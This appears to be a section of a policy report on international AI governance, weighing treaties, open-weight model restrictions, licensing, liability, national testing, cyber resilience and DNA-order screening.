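The UN General Assembly voted to draft a cybercrime treaty in December 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT was released. It adopted the text five years later, and in early 2026 the treaty still lacked most of the ratifications it needed. If an AI treaty begun today took as long to adopt, its text would be ready in late 2031. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, complains more generally that the UN designed many of its procedures in the era of telegrams. National governments can act much faster. In June, the Trump administration restricted two of Anthropic's models within about a day of learning of a problem.

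But a treaty doesn't have to describe the technology. The Budapest Convention, for example, still covers AI-assisted break-ins. A treaty can also leave the details to a list that members update. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. Members agreed in November 2019 to add this group of chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020.

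That was 27 months after the attack, which is quick for diplomacy but slow for AI, where open models trail closed ones by only months. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep danger levels and test methods out of a treaty and let a technical body revise them. It is a weak argument against duties that don't go out of date, such as warning other governments when somebody steals a model's weights.

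### One request, two purposes

A hospital's security engineer and a ransomware gang may both ask a model to find a flaw in a piece of software and show that it can be exploited. The security expert Eric Rescorla calls AI a powerful dual-use tool for this reason, and concludes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) that stopping sophisticated users from misusing models isn't practical. States can't easily write a rule against misuse if nobody can identify it from the request.

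A filter meant to stop attackers can block far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests for help with software flaws, and one in a thousand comes from an attacker. A filter that stops 90% of the attackers' requests and wrongly stops 1% of the others would block 9,000 malicious requests and 99,900 legitimate ones, so about eleven in twelve blocked requests would be legitimate. A provider can reduce these errors by checking who its customers are, but it then has to decide who counts as a defender, and a small company's only IT employee may struggle to prove that they qualify.

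Governments also disagree about what is malicious. Many spy on foreign networks and consider their own spying legitimate, so they could all sign a ban on "malicious" AI use without changing what they do.

These problems rule out a general ban on misuse, but not narrower rules. Criminal courts already deal with dual-use tools by asking what the accused intended. A rule for developers can't depend on what an unknown user intends, but it can single out abilities that few people have a legitimate reason to use and that could kill many people. Some knowledge of biological and chemical weapons fits that description, but finding software flaws doesn't, because every company with a website needs somebody to do it.

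### The open-weight letter and Anthropic's reply

On July 24, 2026, a large group of companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter organised by Microsoft that urged Washington not to restrict open models prematurely. In early August, Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 prompted the campaign. The letter concerns American law, but its argument applies equally to an international rule against publishing weights.

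The signatories accept that publishing weights carries real risks. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. Outside researchers can examine an open model and report its weaknesses, but a closed model can fail in ways they can't detect. The signatories want safeguards based on demonstrated harms, not on the assumption that closed systems are safer.

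Restrictions could also leave users with worse choices. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open models would let other countries take the lead in them. Rescorla adds that a downloaded model may contain a hidden backdoor, so users are safer if developers they trust publish open models too.

Poorer countries have the most to lose from international limits on open models. A clinic in Kenya can run an open model without paying an American company for every query, and no foreign government can switch it off. Hosted models lack that protection, and the American order in June cut off two of them worldwide. At the Security Council, China's ambassador said AI should not become a game only rich countries can play, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).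 Wider access would benefit China's own companies, but it would also benefit users such as the clinic.

Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that the company had never advocated a ban on open models. He doubts that wider access always helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears, a capable model could help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Anthropic wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo rigorous safety tests before release to settle such questions, rather than assume the answer.

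Amodei and the signatories can both be right about different dangers. A company can fix a software flaw within days of its discovery, but vaccinating a whole population takes much longer. Testing every capable model might be a compromise, since it is milder than a ban, but it protects the public only if somebody can delay the release after a bad result. For an open model, that means restricting publication. The two sides would still have to agree on how bad a result must be to justify a delay.

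### Power in fewer hands

If governments license AI developers, only the companies that can afford a licence may survive. If testing, security and paperwork cost $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while one with $20 million would spend half. The open-weight letter warns that relying on a few closed providers weakens competition and creates single points of failure, since one breach or outage would affect everyone who depends on that provider.

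A licence doesn't guarantee care either. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the summer's most instructive incident, the attack on Hugging Face, did not involve open weights. The models belonged to OpenAI, which would surely be among the first to get a licence.

Supporters of licensing can reply that the rules could exempt small developers, as California's law does from its main duties, and that most start-ups couldn't raise enough money to train a frontier model anyway. The exemption will work less well over time, because falling training costs will push governments to extend the duties to smaller companies. The risk of concentration also depends on the rule, since limiting the number of licences protects a large company from rivals, while requiring it to let in independent evaluators reduces its freedom.

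### Rules against misuse as a weapon against critics

The dispute over the UN cybercrime treaty shows how a government could use rules of this kind against its critics. Russia proposed the treaty, and groups such as Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the draft. They objected mainly because it provided for sharing evidence on any crime punishable by at least four years in prison, even if the crime had nothing to do with hacking. In some countries, such crimes include insulting the ruler or having a same-sex relationship.

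Suppose a journalist in exile asks a chatbot to help edit an article that calls her country's president corrupt. If her country punishes such criticism with five years in prison, its police could ask the government of the chatbot provider's country to hand over her conversations. People tell chatbots a great deal, so the records might also identify her sources.

The treaty does state that nothing in it permits the suppression of human rights. Iran tried to delete that clause during the final negotiations in 2024, but lost by 102 votes to 23. A state can also refuse a request for help if the act isn't a crime under its own law, or if it has good grounds to believe the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions. But it isn't obliged to refuse, so two repressive governments can still help each other. Security researchers also complained that the treaty doesn't clearly protect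 people who probe systems in good faith.

An AI agreement that covered "disinformation" or "illegal content" would carry the same danger. China's rules already require AI services to block material that the authorities consider a threat to state power, and a broad treaty could make such blocking look like an international duty. An agreement limited to biological and chemical weapons, weight theft and break-ins would give governments much less to exploit. Supporters would have to accept that it leaves out political manipulation, which worries many of them.

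### Companies that help write the rules

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

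The company had faced the opposite accusation in July, when critics said its doubts about open weights protected its business. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, wrote that who hadn't signed the letter was more interesting than who had, according to The Next Web. Mishcon de Reya argued that Anthropic's warnings about China are a case for American policy rather than a case about safety.

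Both accusations may be partly true, since a company can profit from strict rules for its rivals and lenient ones for itself. Many signatories of the open-weight letter also have a commercial interest, because they sell chips, cloud services or products built on free models. A motive is a reason to check whom a proposal would bind, though it doesn't show that the proposal is bad. Anthropic's proposal to test all capable models would bind Anthropic itself, but the high bar its bill sets for blocking a model would protect every frontier developer, including Anthropic.

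This objection applies to national rules too. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the White House has signed an accord with six frontier developers, and that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. The companies would find it easier to shape a national body they run themselves than a treaty among many governments.

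### Cyber defence and societal resilience

Even if states can't agree on how to keep dangerous abilities from attackers, they can still make attacks less harmful. The UK's cyber agency found that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, and some of that practice is cheap. Researchers at Microsoft estimated in 2023 that asking users for a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, cut the risk of a stolen account by more than 99%. Customers who turn this on may also be more careful in other ways, so the true effect could be smaller, but it is probably still large.

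Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make the broader case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. But they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than the models' abilities will. They want institutions to reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Rescorla similarly concludes from the failure of safeguards that policy has to concentrate on the harm that follows misuse.

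A great practical advantage of resilience is that it protects against many kinds of attacker without anyone having to define misuse, identify the attacker or win China's agreement. A hospital that can restore its records from a backup is safer against Rui, the Brazilian attacker with a downloaded model, and also against a state or a disgruntled employee.

However, if organisations change slowly, as Kapoor and colleagues argue, hospitals and water companies will be slow to improve their defences, while a criminal gang of five people can adopt a new model in an afternoon. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England because many computers lacked an update that Microsoft had released two months earlier. Resilience also costs money that poorer countries may not have, and measures such as backups do not protect people from a pandemic.

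### A head start for defenders

Early access is meant to give slow organisations more time. Anthropic provides it through Project Glasswing. Defenders found thousands of flaws with Mythos Preview, which is better evidence than there is for most alternatives. Even so, Rescorla judges that AI currently favours attackers and may do so for some time.

A developer can start such a programme without foreign help, but it doesn't control how long the advantage lasts. If it gives defenders six months and a foreign company publishes a similar model after four, the defenders lose a third of their time.

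### Liability, national testing and standards

Liability gives companies a financial reason to invest in safeguards before a regulator tells them to. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and AI systems, applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer.

The directive's main limitation for misuse is that it lets people claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for money they sent to a scammer. Most AI misuse recorded so far therefore falls outside it. It also excludes free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. In any liability case, the victim must connect the harm to a particular model, which is rarely possible after a cyberattack.

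National testing has a better record. US and UK government testers have examined Chinese open models and published results useful to any government, without needing Beijing's permission. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would watch AI closely through its Department of Justice, so even the strongest opponent of international rules accepts some national oversight. But testing a foreign open model doesn't stop anyone from downloading it, as the GLM-5.3 case showed.

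Technical standards need less diplomacy than a treaty, because engineers can write them and large customers can insist on them. Rescorla suggests better ways to prove that legitimate content is authentic, since nobody can reliably detect all fakes. For example, a news agency could digitally sign its photographs. That would help readers who check, but it wouldn't prevent the harm when a teenager makes a fake nude of a classmate, because that harm doesn't depend on anyone believing the picture is real.

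| Alternative | What a country can do alone | What depends on other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence and resilience | Require backups, updates and secure log-ins; help victims recover | Early warning of attacks seen elsewhere |
| Early access for defenders | Get its own developers to give defenders a head start | How long the head start lasts |
| Liability | Let victims sue domestic companies and importers | Collecting money from a foreign developer |
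| National testing or licensing | Test any model it can obtain; restrict its own companies and market | Delaying a foreign release |
| Technical standards | Demand them in public contracts | Making products from different countries work together |
| DNA synthesis checks | Make domestic suppliers check orders and customers | Suppliers abroad |

### Checks on DNA orders

Governments can act against biological weapons at a point where the attacker needs physical materials. Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague.

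DNA suppliers' screening checks are far from perfect. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled disguised test orders for pieces of a dangerous virus. In 2025, Wittmann and colleagues showed in *Science* that screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. After they worked with the software's makers on an update, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. They tested the sequences only on computers, but the study shows that defenders can repair this kind of safeguard quickly when they cooperate, although the update only helps if suppliers screen their orders.

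DNA screening still depends partly on foreign governments, because the checks are voluntary in many countries and a buyer whose order is rejected in one country can try a supplier in another. An international rule on screening would avoid several of the objections to an AI treaty. It wouldn't restrict open models or require anyone to define misuse of AI. Inspectors could also check compliance by placing test orders, without seeing a company's secrets.
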